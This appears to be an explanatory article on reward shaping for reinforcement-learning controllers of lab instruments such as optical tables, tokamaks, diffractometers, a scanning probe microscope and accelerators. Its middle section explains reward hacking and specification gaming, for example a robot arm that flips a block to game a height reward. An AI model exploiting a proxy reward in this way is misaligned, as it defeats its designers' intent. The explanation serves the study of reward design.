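# Reward shaping and reward hacking in reinforcement-learning control of physical instruments

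## What does a reward function do in an instrument controller?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The formula that computes the reward is the reward function. Researchers have used the method to steer laser beams into optical fibres, align crystals with an X-ray beam and shape the plasma in a fusion device. In each case a person had to write the reward function, because the instrument doesn't supply one. If the reward comes too rarely, the program may learn nothing from it. Designers therefore often practise reward shaping, which means adding to the reward or changing it so that it also grades partial success. However, a program may find a way to collect the shaped reward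 without doing the task.

### The loop on an optical table

An optical fibre accepts laser light efficiently only if the beam arrives at the right spot and angle. Two mirrors that each tilt about a horizontal and a vertical axis can align the beam, but adjusting them by hand is tedious. Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues (2024), in *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics*, put a stepper motor on each of the four axes and a power meter at the far end of the fibre. About once a second, their program receives an observation containing the last few moves and the power readings around them. It then outputs an action of four numbers between −1 and 1, one per motor, each giving a move as a fraction of the 6,000-step maximum. After the motors turn, the reward function converts the new power reading into a reward. The reward is large when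 the share of light entering the fibre passes a goal such as 90%, negative when the share drops below 5%, and otherwise small and rising with the power.

The standard vocabulary attaches to this loop. The policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action from what it observes, usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit; on the optical table the limit was 30 actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually weighted down:

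G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward does not affect the search.

Training has converged when further training no longer changes performance. Richtmann and colleagues let each run continue until its return began to converge, which took about 40,000 actions, or 20 hours, for goals up to 87%, and 200,000 actions, or nearly four days, for a goal of 90%. A converged policy can still be imperfect; in tests, one of the policies trained for the 90% goal reached it in roughly nine out of ten episodes. A policy can also converge without solving the task at all, as a case from a fusion device will show.

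The reward function is used only during training. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for the magnet coils of TCV, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device) in Lausanne, and they note that the reward is not computed while the finished controller runs. A classical feedback loop continuously measures or estimates its error and acts to reduce it, whereas a trained policy only maps measurements to coil voltages. A mistake in the reward can therefore affect the running controller only through the mapping the policy learned in training.

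Most research on reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where, according to *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), the program can observe the whole system, there are no delays, and bad actions have no real consequences. Learning on an instrument is harder, partly because each action takes real time. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) used simulation for the 200,000 training steps needed by a policy that aligns cubic crystals from their X-ray diffraction patterns. A single pattern from their cubic test crystal takes 60 seconds to expose, so the same training on the instrument would have required about 139 days for the exposures alone. Even simulation is slow for the tokamak, where the simulator needs about five hours to produce one second of plasma,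 or 10,000 control steps.

The sensors also miss much of the true state. Four mirror angles produce one power reading, so many different misalignments give the same number. Richtmann and colleagues chose not to add the motor positions to the observation because the best positions drift, and a policy trained with them could not handle a change of alignment. The positions would also have been unreliable, because the motors have no encoder to confirm a move and each axis has a dead zone, a range of commanded steps that does not change the power reading. The size of this dead zone differs between axes. The same action therefore has different effects at different times, and the motors cannot reliably return to a setting that worked.

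A controller can also do damage. On the optical table, laser safety and the risk to equipment required a limit on how far the motors could travel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the power of an optical trap holding one atom. A bad policy loses the atom immediately, so the run yields too little data to trigger an update and the bad policy stays in place. To get past this, the experimenters forced a training step after 12 consecutive runs without an update.

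These constraints determine which rewards are available. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that real systems rarely have a good simulator. Where one exists, the reward can use quantities that no sensor measures. For example, a program that simulates a crystal's diffraction pattern also stores the crystal's exact orientation, so it can reward each degree of progress toward the target orientation. On the optical table, the reward has to be computed from the power meter's readings.

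### Four rewards for one stage

A simplified motorised stage with positions 0 to 10 is enough to compare the common kinds of reward. The stage starts at 0, and the target is 10. Each action moves it by one position or leaves it where it is. The episode ends when the stage reaches the target or after 20 steps.

A sparse reward is the same everywhere except at success or failure; here it is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A step penalty is a constant negative reward, here −1, for every step, including the one that reaches the target. A dense reward varies from step to step and so reflects partial success. One kind is the distance-based reward, which the designer computes from the instrument's distance to its target; on the stage it is minus the number of positions remaining after the step. A progress reward is a distance-based reward equal to the reduction in distance made by one step: +1 for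 a move towards the target, −1 for a move away, and 0 for standing still. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), defines the sparse reward as an indicator that equals 1 when state s accomplishes goal g. It gives the plain distance-based reward as −d(s, g), a remedy for the sparsity of the indicator.

With no discounting (γ = 1), three behaviours earn the following returns.

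| Behaviour | Sparse | Step penalty | Distance-based | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 1 | −10 | −45 | +10 |
| Standing still at 0 | 0 | −20 | −200 | 0 |
| Back and forth between 0 and 1 | 0 | −20 | −190 | 0 |

The straight run scores highest in every column. The columns differ in how they reward a controller that has not yet found the target, as is the case for an untrained controller. Under the sparse reward and the step penalty, standing still and moving back and forth earn the same reward at each step and in total, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring either. Under the distance-based reward, their totals differ by 10 because the moving stage spends half its time one position closer to the target. The progress reward gives both a total of 0, but it gives +1 for each forward move and −1 for each backward move, so even an episode that never reaches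 the target provides information about which actions were good.

Without discounting, the sparse reward does not favor speed, because a controller that arrives on the twentieth step earns the same reward of 1 as one that goes straight to the target. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the slower controller's return to about 0.83 and the direct one's to about 0.91, so the faster route earns more. The step penalty penalizes delay directly, but on this stage it also gives a controller that arrives on the last permitted step the same −20 as one that never moves.

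Designers often add a terminal bonus, a one-time reward given when the episode ends in success. Oppliger and colleagues combined a form of progress reward with a bonus of 100 for reaching the crystal's target orientation. According to *RDA* (2026), a study of automated reward design, the official dense rewards of ManiSkill, a robotics benchmark, typically also combine a distance-based term with a success bonus.

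Papers in this literature use the word "sparse" in different ways. *RDA* uses it for a reward of 1 at success and 0 otherwise, while Oppliger and colleagues use it for a constant step penalty. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two as settings of a single sparse formula. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, offer a stricter definition, under which rewards are sparse if nearly all transitions give the same base reward and a small, non-zero fraction give more. A base of −1 would qualify if the step that reaches the target gave a higher reward than the rest. The step penalty in the table does not qualify, since its last step carries the same penalty as any other. When an instrument paper claims to have beaten a sparse reward, readers should check which of the two it means, because a step penalty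 penalizes every additional step and a 0-or-1 reward does not.

### Hacks, and two failures that resemble them

The true objective is what the designer wants from the instrument, measured independently of the reward. A proxy is a measurable quantity the designer rewards instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the objective across the behaviour they expect. For example, average car speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow as long as people drive as they usually do. Optimisation can lead to behaviour nobody expected, where the proxy no longer correlates with the objective.

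*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. For example, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a block was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead. The term applies to any kind of optimiser. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a reinforcement learner, in which the return rises but the true objective does not.

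Suppose the stage's reward function gave +1 for every move towards the target and no penalty for moves away. A controller that advances to position 6 and stays there would receive 6, while one that moves back and forth between 0 and 1 would receive 10 and end where it began. If the true objective is the final distance from the target, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this reversal as its formal criterion. Two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Penalising moves away from the target removes the reversal in this example. Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a function of the state, generalises this fix.

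Almost every pair of reward functions is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Knowing that a proxy is hackable therefore reveals little about any particular training run, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that such a proxy may still induce a policy that performs well. Laidlaw and colleagues instead say that a hack has occurred if optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the true objective worse off than under a reference behaviour, called the base policy. In a laboratory, the alignment routine already in use would be a natural choice of base policy. This threshold usefully excludes results that are merely mediocre, which are common and usually have more ordinary causes.

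One such cause is that the controller has not learned the task. Tracey and colleagues trained a program to stretch a simulated plasma, move it and then divert it, which means reshaping the magnetic field so that a null point in the field, rather than the wall, sets the plasma's edge. The training reward climbed smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and levelled off with the plasma still round and undiverted. The policy appeared to have converged, but the hardest part of the task was undone. This was not reward hacking, though it looked like it, because the missing 20 points were for diverting the plasma. After several days of training, the program learned to do this and the reward rose to nearly 100. In another of their tasks, using a very exacting reward from the start of training produced policies that mostly failed to form the required plasma shape. Those policies also scored badly on the reward,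 so they had not gained reward at the objective's expense.

The other cause is inaccuracy, where the controller does the task but misses by a little. Policies from an earlier project on the same tokamak held the plasma current near its target with a persistent offset. Tracey and colleagues traced this to the network, which acted only on present measurements and so could not accumulate its own past error. When they added the running average of that error as an observation, the offset shrank considerably in simulation. A reward function can also contribute to inaccuracy if it reaches its maximum some distance short of the target, but a policy that settles there has still done most of what the designer asked.

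In practice, these cases differ in how much a better learner helps. More training or a stronger algorithm tends to cure a failure to learn and may reduce an inaccuracy, but it does not cure a hack. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to how the designer specified the task, and warn that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one would have missed. In the typical run that Skalse and colleagues describe, the true reward and the proxy both improve at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The return alone cannot reveal this collapse, so someone has to measure the true objective separately. Richtmann and colleagues judged their controllers by the same power readings that supplied the reward. This is reasonable for fibre coupling, since transmitted light is very nearly what they wanted, but a faulty reading would have distorted both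 the training and the test.

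## When can a controller learn from a sparse reward?

A controller learns nothing from a 0-or-1 reward until it first reaches the target. Most learning algorithms estimate the return from each action and correct that estimate after every step, using the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, the estimates stay at zero. Algorithms that compare whole episodes do no better, because every failed episode has the same return. The controller can only act at random until it happens to hit the target, so whether a sparse reward is practical depends largely on how long that takes.

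### The wait for the first success

Suppose the motorised stage moves one position forwards or backwards at random, except at position 0, where the track is closed and it can only move forwards. Let h(k) be the average number of steps it needs to reach position N from position k. Then

h(N) = 0, h(0) = 1 + h(1), and otherwise h(k) = 1 + ½h(k−1) + ½h(k+1).

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) uses equations of this kind to calculate how long random walks take. Here they give an average of 2k + 1 steps for the stage to get from position k to position k + 1, which is one step from position 0, three from position 1, and five from position 2. The first N odd numbers add up to N², so the whole journey takes N² steps on average. That is 100 steps for N = 10. For N = 100 it is 10,000 steps, which take about 2.8 hours at one second per action.

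These averages assume that nothing interrupts the walk. If the stage returns to 0 after every 20 steps, only about 5% of episodes reach position 10, and the average wait rises from 100 steps to about 370, because each reset erases the stage's progress. The time limit therefore affects how long the controller waits for a reward, even when it isn't part of the reward function.

With more axes, the target becomes a smaller share of the space. Four axes with 100 positions each have 100 million combinations. A controller that tried a random combination every second would need more than three years on average to find a particular one. If the target tolerated ten positions on each axis, one combination in 10,000 would succeed and the average wait would drop to 2.8 hours. A controller that moves in small steps usually waits longer because it keeps revisiting places it has just left. Koenig notes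 that a random walk on an infinite grid is sure to reach its target eventually in one or two dimensions, but not in more. *The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces* (Moore and Atkeson, 1995) therefore treats non-uniform exploration as essential in high dimensions.

The wait for a sparse reward therefore also depends on how far the instrument starts from the target and how wide the target is. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019), a set of artificial test tasks, varies reward density, the greatest distance between two states and target radius separately, because each makes learning harder in its own way. An experimenter who can start the instrument closer to the target, or accept a wider target at first, may be able to keep the sparse reward.

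Tasks in which a mistake destroys all progress are much harder. Koenig analyses a row of n states in which every state after the first offers one action that leads forwards and one that leads back to the start. A random walk needs 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps on average to reach the end. That is 1,534 steps for a row with ten forward moves, compared with 100 on the ordinary track, and about 1.6 million for a row with twenty.

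### Why a step penalty drives exploration

In the early 1990s, the accepted view was that a learner with no prior knowledge could need a number of steps exponential in the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in the rewards or in the initial estimates avoids this. They studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. At each step it takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state and then, in their version, replaces that estimate:

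Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and all value estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first success. Until then, the algorithm keeps no record of which actions it has tried. If it breaks ties at random, it performs a random walk, and if it breaks them by a fixed rule, it may loop forever.

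A reward of −1 per step changes the controller's estimates from the first move. The estimate for each action it has tried falls to −1 or lower, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 0, so in each state it prefers actions it has not tried. On the one-axis stage, with no discounting, a learner that breaks every tie by stepping backwards first steps forward to a new position, then repeatedly goes back one step and forward two. It reaches position 10 after 28 steps and position 100 after 298, while a random walk takes an average of 100 and 10,000 steps.

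Failed episodes on the stage still all earn −20, so an algorithm that compared only their returns would learn nothing from them. Q-learning benefits from the penalty because its initial estimates are too optimistic and each step corrects one of them. Koenig showed that the goal reward works equally well without the penalty if the estimates start at 1 instead of 0 and the rewards are discounted, because the estimates again start at least as high as anything the controller can earn.

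In both cases, the learner reaches its first success in at most order n³ steps, where n is the number of states. Koenig and Simmons proved in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a worst case of lower order. On some tasks, a learner still does better if it builds a map of the states it has seen and plans with it. In one family of tasks that they constructed, such a learner needs at most order n² steps, while plain Q-learning can need order n³. Koenig and Simmons (1996) give a fuller treatment in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, which presents the results as guidance for experimenters on how to represent a task so that a learner can solve it.

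An instrument breaks several of the assumptions. The proofs for Q-learning cover deterministic tasks in which the controller always knows its state, and Koenig left random outcomes to future work. When outcomes vary, the controller must try each action many times, and a few unlucky results can lower an estimate so much that it never tries that action again. With a neural network, correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar states and actions, including untried ones. The bound also grows quickly with the number of axes, because n counts every combination of their positions. If failure ends the episode, a step penalty can make failing early score better than continuing. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) examines the choice between the two rewards in the presence of traps such as staircases,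 where arriving matters more than arriving quickly.

### What predicted success on four robots

The best evidence that a step penalty can work on hardware comes from *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, by Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024). They first compared three rewards on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target. The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target, or +1 for each step inside it. The contact reward was +1 inside the target and 0 outside. Episodes with either of these rewards lasted 1,000 steps. The step penalty was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target almost at rest, which ended the episode. They trained 30 policies with each reward, using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates returns.

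Policies learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the step penalty, which also produced more erratic learning curves. Once training was finished, the order was reversed. Policies trained with the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast as those trained with the guiding reward on the easier version of the task and about twice as fast on the harder one, and they stayed inside it longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored the step-penalty policies by the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on that reward in the easier version and beat them in the harder one.

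The policies trained on the guiding reward had not found the best way to earn it. This was not reward hacking, since a hack would have raised the guiding reward. The tasks also differed in more than their rewards. Only the step-penalty task ended on arrival, and only that task required the arm to slow down, which policies trained on the other two rewards struggled to do. The result therefore favours the step-penalty task design as a whole, not its reward alone. It also covers only one guiding reward, which a more careful designer might have improved.

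To find out when the step penalty works, Vasan and colleagues counted how many times an untrained policy, acting at random, reached the goal ("hits") in 20,000 steps. They varied this count by changing the time limit, and in simulation the tasks and time limits with more hits also gave better learning. They concluded, as a rule of thumb, that an average of ten hits per 20,000 steps is enough. That figure depends on the settings of their algorithm, which stored the last 100,000 steps and drew 256 of them at random for each update. At this rate, about one update in eight included a step that reached the goal.

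They then applied the rule to four robots that learned from camera images: two industrial-style arms, a UR5 and a Franka, and two mobile robots, a Create and a small Anki Vector. The untrained policies averaged about 14 hits on the UR5, 19 on the Create and 11 on the Vector. On the Franka they averaged about 13 with time limits of 3 or 6 seconds but below 8 with a limit of 30 seconds, so a longer episode can also hurt. Although resetting the stage had erased its progress, resetting the arm gave it a new starting position, which helps when a robot has wandered somewhere unproductive.

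All four robots learned their tasks, in five runs each. They needed 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience, excluding time for resets and battery charging. On the two arms, the step-penalty policies were marginally faster than those trained on a guiding reward and held the target for longer. However, every robot passed the threshold with at least one time limit, so the hardware results provide little evidence about tasks well below it. The evidence that too few hits lead to poor learning comes mainly from simulation.

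The rule gives a rough limit on distance for the one-axis stage. Ten hits in 20,000 steps means one every 2,000, which a random walk achieves if the target is no more than about 45 positions away. At 100 positions, it would average only two hits in the same 20,000 steps. The test's 20,000 steps took between 13 and 33 minutes on a robot, but they would take five and a half hours at one action per second and two weeks on a diffractometer that needs a 60-second exposure for each action.

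### Ways to supply the first success

If the untrained controller succeeds too rarely, the experimenter can keep the sparse reward and change the training data. Hindsight relabelling does this by treating a failed run as a success at a different goal. It requires a policy that takes the goal as an input, as in *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019), where an episode succeeds when the distance to its goal falls below a threshold. If a run on the stage aims for position 10 but ends at position 4, the learner stores it twice, once with the original goal and once with position 4 as the goal. In the second copy, the last move earns the success reward. The learner can then learn how to reach position 4, and a network trained on many such goals may generalise towards position 10.

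*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) cites earlier work in which a sparse reward combined with a suitable algorithm outperformed poorly shaped dense rewards. Relabelling works only if the experimenter can tell which goal a failed run achieved. A power reading makes this easy, since a run that aimed for 90% transmission and peaked at 60% can be relabelled as a success for a goal of 60%. Camera images make it harder, because two images of the same state can differ. Vasan and colleagues describe the original 2017 relabelling method as limited in vision-based tasks, and note that an extension to images restricted how the camera could be set up.

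Another remedy is to start near the goal. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains from a wide set of starting states around the goal, because learning directly from a sparse reward is extremely difficult and shaping takes time to engineer for each task. In the random walk, the average wait from position k is N² − k² steps, so a stage that starts at position 99 of 100 needs 199 steps on average, instead of 10,000 from position 0. Once the controller succeeds from there, the experimenter can move the start further away. This works well for instruments that a person can align by hand and then disturb slightly. It is harder when the starting state is difficult to prepare or the motors don't return reliably to a setting. Vasan and colleagues tried a related approach on their two arms, shrinking the target during training, but they present it only as a single demonstration.

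Demonstrations give the learner examples of success that it did not have to find by itself. An operator completes the task while the software records observations, actions and rewards. The learner then trains on these records along with its own attempts. The operator must use actions available to the controller, and the recording becomes less useful as the instrument drifts. A policy that has already learned the task under slightly different conditions can serve much the same purpose, as one did in an experiment with a scanning probe microscope.

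### Lifting a molecule off a surface

Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to pull single molecules out of a layer. A scanning probe microscope positions a sharp tip above a surface to within less than the width of an atom. The surface was silver, covered with a compact layer of PTCDA, a flat organic molecule. When the tip comes close, one of the molecule's oxygen atoms can bond to it, and the tip can then peel the molecule away. Hydrogen bonds hold the molecule to its neighbours, and on most random paths the combined pull of these bonds and the surface breaks the molecule's bond to the tip.

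The controller observed only the tip's three coordinates. Each of its five actions raised the tip by 0.1 ångström (0.01 nanometres), and four of them also moved it 0.3 ångström sideways, each in a different direction. The reward was +1 for lifting the molecule free, −1 for breaking the bond, and +0.01 for every other step. After a break, the molecule dropped back into place and the tip returned to the start, much as in Koenig's row of states with resets. The task was easier than that row, however, because breaks clustered around two heights rather than being a risk at every step.

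Leinen and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the reward this simple. The microscope cannot observe the positions of the atoms, so the researchers had little basis for judging whether an intermediate step was good. A badly chosen shaped reward can also induce unwanted behaviour, a bias that a sparse reward avoids. The two outcomes were easy to detect. A broken bond reduced the current between tip and surface at least tenfold. The molecule is 11.5 ångström long, so if the tip was more than 14 ångström up and still in contact with it, the molecule had to be free. An experimenter then checked the result independently of the reward by putting the molecule down elsewhere and imaging the gap it had left.

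They describe the +0.01 as slight shaping, added because each step separates the molecule a little further from the surface. At the start of a lift, however, these bonuses outweigh the final +1. A full lift takes about 140 steps, so with their discount factor of 0.97 the final +1 is initially worth only about 0.014, while the bonuses are together worth about 0.33. The initial return therefore mostly measures how high the tip gets before the episode ends. This fits their aim of having the controller explore near paths on which it had previously got far.

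The controller also had to learn quickly, because the atoms at the end of the tip sometimes rearrange, which can invalidate everything it has learned about safe paths. In a simulation that Leinen and colleagues built around a successful path from earlier experiments, a standard algorithm typically needed more than 150 episodes, and the tip might change before then. They modified the algorithm in two ways. First, they added a learned model, like the map that Koenig and Simmons had considered, which generated 90% of the training data by combining the predictable movement of the tip with the known locations of past breaks. Second, they gave more weight to the worst actions available at the next step, so that a break lowered the value estimates for steps well before it. Together, these changes sped up learning enough to try the method on the microscope.

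The controller succeeded there with many tips, and one published image shows 16 gaps it made in the layer. A removal typically took 5 to 10 minutes, but the experimenters had slowed the process so that they could watch. Some tips bonded too weakly for the controller to succeed, and the statistics exclude the 20% of removal experiments in which the tip changed. Controllers that had already solved the task once with another tip needed fewer episodes on average than untrained ones, and from the start they tended to move in the sideways direction that almost all successful paths shared.

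The experimenters counted the episodes a fresh controller needed for its first removal, so up to that point it had learned only from breaks and per-step bonuses, never from the +1 for success. Each break marked a place to avoid, and the bonuses favoured longer attempts. A reward that stayed at 0 until success would have given the controller nothing to learn from. Avoiding breaks was not enough on its own. Leinen and colleagues tested a rule that kept the tip as far as possible from all earlier breaks, and it ran into dead ends and never freed a molecule.

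The controller could not earn extra reward by wasting time, as a bonus for every step would normally encourage, because every action raised the tip by a tenth of an ångström. The bonus therefore grew only as the tip rose, and it stopped accumulating when the molecule came free or the bond broke. All successful lifts took the same number of steps and earned the same total.

The microscope's controller could not keep collecting reward by hovering, because none of its actions moved the tip sideways without raising it. With such an action, hovering forever at a safe height would have been worth 0.01/(1 − 0.97), or about 0.33. A complete lift is worth about 0.34 from the start, so a chance of just over 1% of breaking the bond at 2 ångström, the height where breaks were most common, would have made hovering the better choice.

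## How much does it help to reward progress towards the target?

The designers of the microscope's reward had no way to judge a step in the middle of a lift. On many other instruments the target is a known position, angle or image, so a designer can compute whether a move brought the instrument closer and give a progress reward if it did. In two recent studies, one on aligning crystals and the other on aligning lenses, a progress reward did slightly better than a step penalty.

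### Turning a crystal to a symmetry axis

Many scattering experiments need a crystal with one of its symmetry axes along the beam. When an axis points along an X-ray beam, the X-rays scattered by the crystal form a symmetrical pattern of spots on a detector. To find the axis, an experimenter records a pattern, turns the crystal and repeats until the pattern is symmetrical. Some neutron experiments need dozens or even hundreds of crystals aligned this way.

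Oppliger and colleagues trained a policy to choose the turns. It receives the pattern as an image of 84 by 84 pixels and outputs two rotation angles of up to 10° each. An episode succeeds when the crystal comes within 5° of a target axis, and it fails after 50 steps. The reward for step t is

R = 100(d_before − d_after) / (d_start × √t)

Here d_before and d_after are the angles to the nearest target axis before and after the move, and d_start is that angle at the start of the episode. Reaching the target adds a bonus of 100.

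Suppose a crystal starts 40° from its target and moves 10° closer at every step. The first step earns 25, the second about 18, the third about 14 and the fourth 12.5, plus the bonus. A first step of 10° in the wrong direction would have earned −25. Dividing by d_start limits the progress reward for a direct run to 100, however far away it started. Dividing by √t makes the same progress worth less later in the episode, which favours speed. It also means that a move forwards and a later move back no longer cancel, which affects whether the reward preserves the best policy.

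The alternative was a reward of −1 per step with the same bonus of 100. Oppliger and colleagues trained policies for cubic crystals five times with each reward, changing only the random seed. Policies trained with the step penalty learned more slowly but performed as well as the others by the end of training. Oppliger and colleagues describe learning with the progress reward as "faster and more reliable", but in their account of the comparison they report only a difference in speed.

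The target was fairly easy to find by chance, which may explain why the step penalty caught up. A cubic crystal has three equivalent axes, and the controller can use either end of each. The 5° circles around these six directions cover about 1.1% of all directions. A controller that tried orientations at random would succeed about once in 90 tries, or more than 200 times in 20,000, far above the ten hits in 20,000 steps that Vasan and colleagues proposed as a rule of thumb for their robots. The 10° limit on each step changes the figure somewhat, but the margin is wide.

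Hexagonal and tetragonal crystals have only one such axis, so random orientations would succeed about once in 260 tries. A progress reward might make a larger difference there, but Oppliger and colleagues compared the rewards only on cubic crystals. On the other two types, even policies trained with the progress reward needed fewer steps per alignment when training started close to the target than when it covered the full range of starting angles from the beginning. The starting angles were at first limited to 15°, and the limit rose by another 15° whenever the success rate over 3,000 episodes passed 90%.

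The policies also worked on real crystals, which Oppliger and colleagues mounted on a robot arm. They ran 50 alignments of a cubic crystal, 25 of a hexagonal one and 25 of a tetragonal one, which took on average one to two steps more than in simulation. To prepare the policies for real patterns, the researchers had varied the simulated detector distance, shifted and removed spots, and added false ones. A separate image classifier decided when a real run had reached its target. A policy trained with the progress reward can therefore transfer to an instrument, but these tests don't show whether one trained with the step penalty would have transferred less well.

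The distance in this reward is the true angle, which the simulator supplies. On the diffractometer, software can calculate the orientation from the spots, but it usually needs details such as the crystal's lattice constants, which the policy was meant to do without. Faster learning would help most on the diffractometer, because every training step there needs an exposure, but the reward function can't get the angle directly.

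### Aligning lenses by comparing images

In camera manufacturing, a robot must position a lens system in front of an image sensor. The best position varies because the individual lenses in each system may sit off-centre or at a tilt. In *Active Alignments of Lens Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Burkhardt, Schmähling and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for this task in a simulator that traces light through the lenses. The controller receives only the sensor's image, at 50 by 50 pixels, and uses it to shift and tilt the lens system. The simulator distorts each movement slightly, as a real robot would.

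The researchers first computed a reference image O* by averaging 1,000 simulated images from a perfectly aligned system. An alignment succeeds when the difference between the current image and the reference falls below a threshold. They measured this difference as a single number, ‖O − O*‖, which combines the differences in brightness at every pixel. Their progress reward was

R = ‖O_before − O*‖ − ‖O_after − O*‖

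and the alternative was −1 per step. Neither included a terminal bonus.

Without discounting, the progress rewards in an episode add up to the first image difference minus the last. A controller that takes 50 steps to reach an image therefore gets the same total progress reward as one that takes five. The step penalty, however, lowers the slower controller's total reward with each extra step.

Burkhardt and colleagues tested six set-ups, combining two or three lenses with no, low or high manufacturing variation. They trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy using its most recent episodes. When they set the final success threshold from the start, the controller failed to reach it, even with long episodes. They therefore began with a looser threshold and cut it by 10% each time the controller succeeded within 20 steps in five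 consecutive evaluations.

Each controller trained for 1.5 million steps, which took about five days. With the progress reward, the trained controllers reached the target region in fewer than ten steps in all six set-ups. They were faster than Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method that uses the results so far to choose each new position, even though the researchers had shrunk its search space to about 8% of the controllers'.

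Burkhardt and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two rewards. With three lenses, the controller trained on the progress reward needed only slightly fewer moves to reach the target region than the one trained on the step penalty. Oppliger and colleagues, by contrast, measured how quickly a controller learns. Burkhardt and colleagues also compared only their best controllers, so the slight difference could reflect luck in training as well as the choice of reward.

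The gradual threshold probably helped most with the step penalty, because early successes give some of the guidance that a progress reward would otherwise provide. The same method also helped on the optical table, where the reward already rose with the power in the fibre. Richtmann and colleagues raised the goal in small increments from 85% to 90% over the first 100,000 steps, and their controller reached the 90% goal faster than one trained on that goal from the start.

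A real sensor can supply an image difference, unlike the crystal's true angle, but the image difference is a less direct measure of distance. Two positions equally far from the best one can give very different images, and with imperfect lenses no position reproduces the reference exactly. The progress reward partly avoids this last problem because it subtracts one image difference from another, which cancels any part that stays constant. A fixed success threshold doesn't remove that constant part, so a threshold that suits a good lens system may be out of reach for a poor one.

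### Distances on particle accelerators

Accelerator operators can often calculate the distance to the target directly, because monitors along the beamline measure the beam's position and the operators know where it should be. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), Kain and colleagues trained controllers on two machines at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The reward was minus the root-mean-square deviation of the beam from its reference path. The survey also describes a controller by Kaiser, Stein and Eichler for an accelerator at DESY, a German research centre. They trained it without using the real machine and rewarded it for progress, measured as the improvement in the logarithm of the beam error.

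A reward can guide a controller without giving its precise distance from the target. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) reports that a stepwise reward converged faster than comparable continuous ones for tuning beams in CERN's Proton Synchrotron. The stepwise reward divides the error into bands, with the same penalty for every step within a band and smaller penalties in bands closer to the target. Reaching the target earns 100 and ends the episode. The paper calls this reward sparse, but it is dense in the sense used here because it distinguishes a poor setting from a better one. The result therefore favours coarse distance information over fine, but it doesn't show that sparse rewards work better than dense ones.

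The motorised stage has 100 positions, and a random walk takes 10,000 steps on average to reach the target. Suppose the designer divides the track into five bands of 20 positions and the controller learns, as soon as it enters a band, never to fall back into the previous one. Each band then takes 20² = 400 steps on average, and the whole journey 2,000. Real learning is less tidy, but the example shows that a banded reward can remove most of the wait without scoring every move. Bands may also hide small fluctuations in a noisy measurement, which a continuous reward would pass on to the learner.

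Noise limits how precisely a reward can usefully measure distance to the target. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (2025) describes a controller for a cyclotron, a type of circular accelerator, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Its reward includes the error in the beam's timing, or phase, at eight probes. The experimenters chose a success threshold corresponding to phase errors of about 1°, as a compromise between the probes' noise and what accelerator physicists would consider a well-tuned beam. A controller trying to reduce the errors further would partly be responding to noise.

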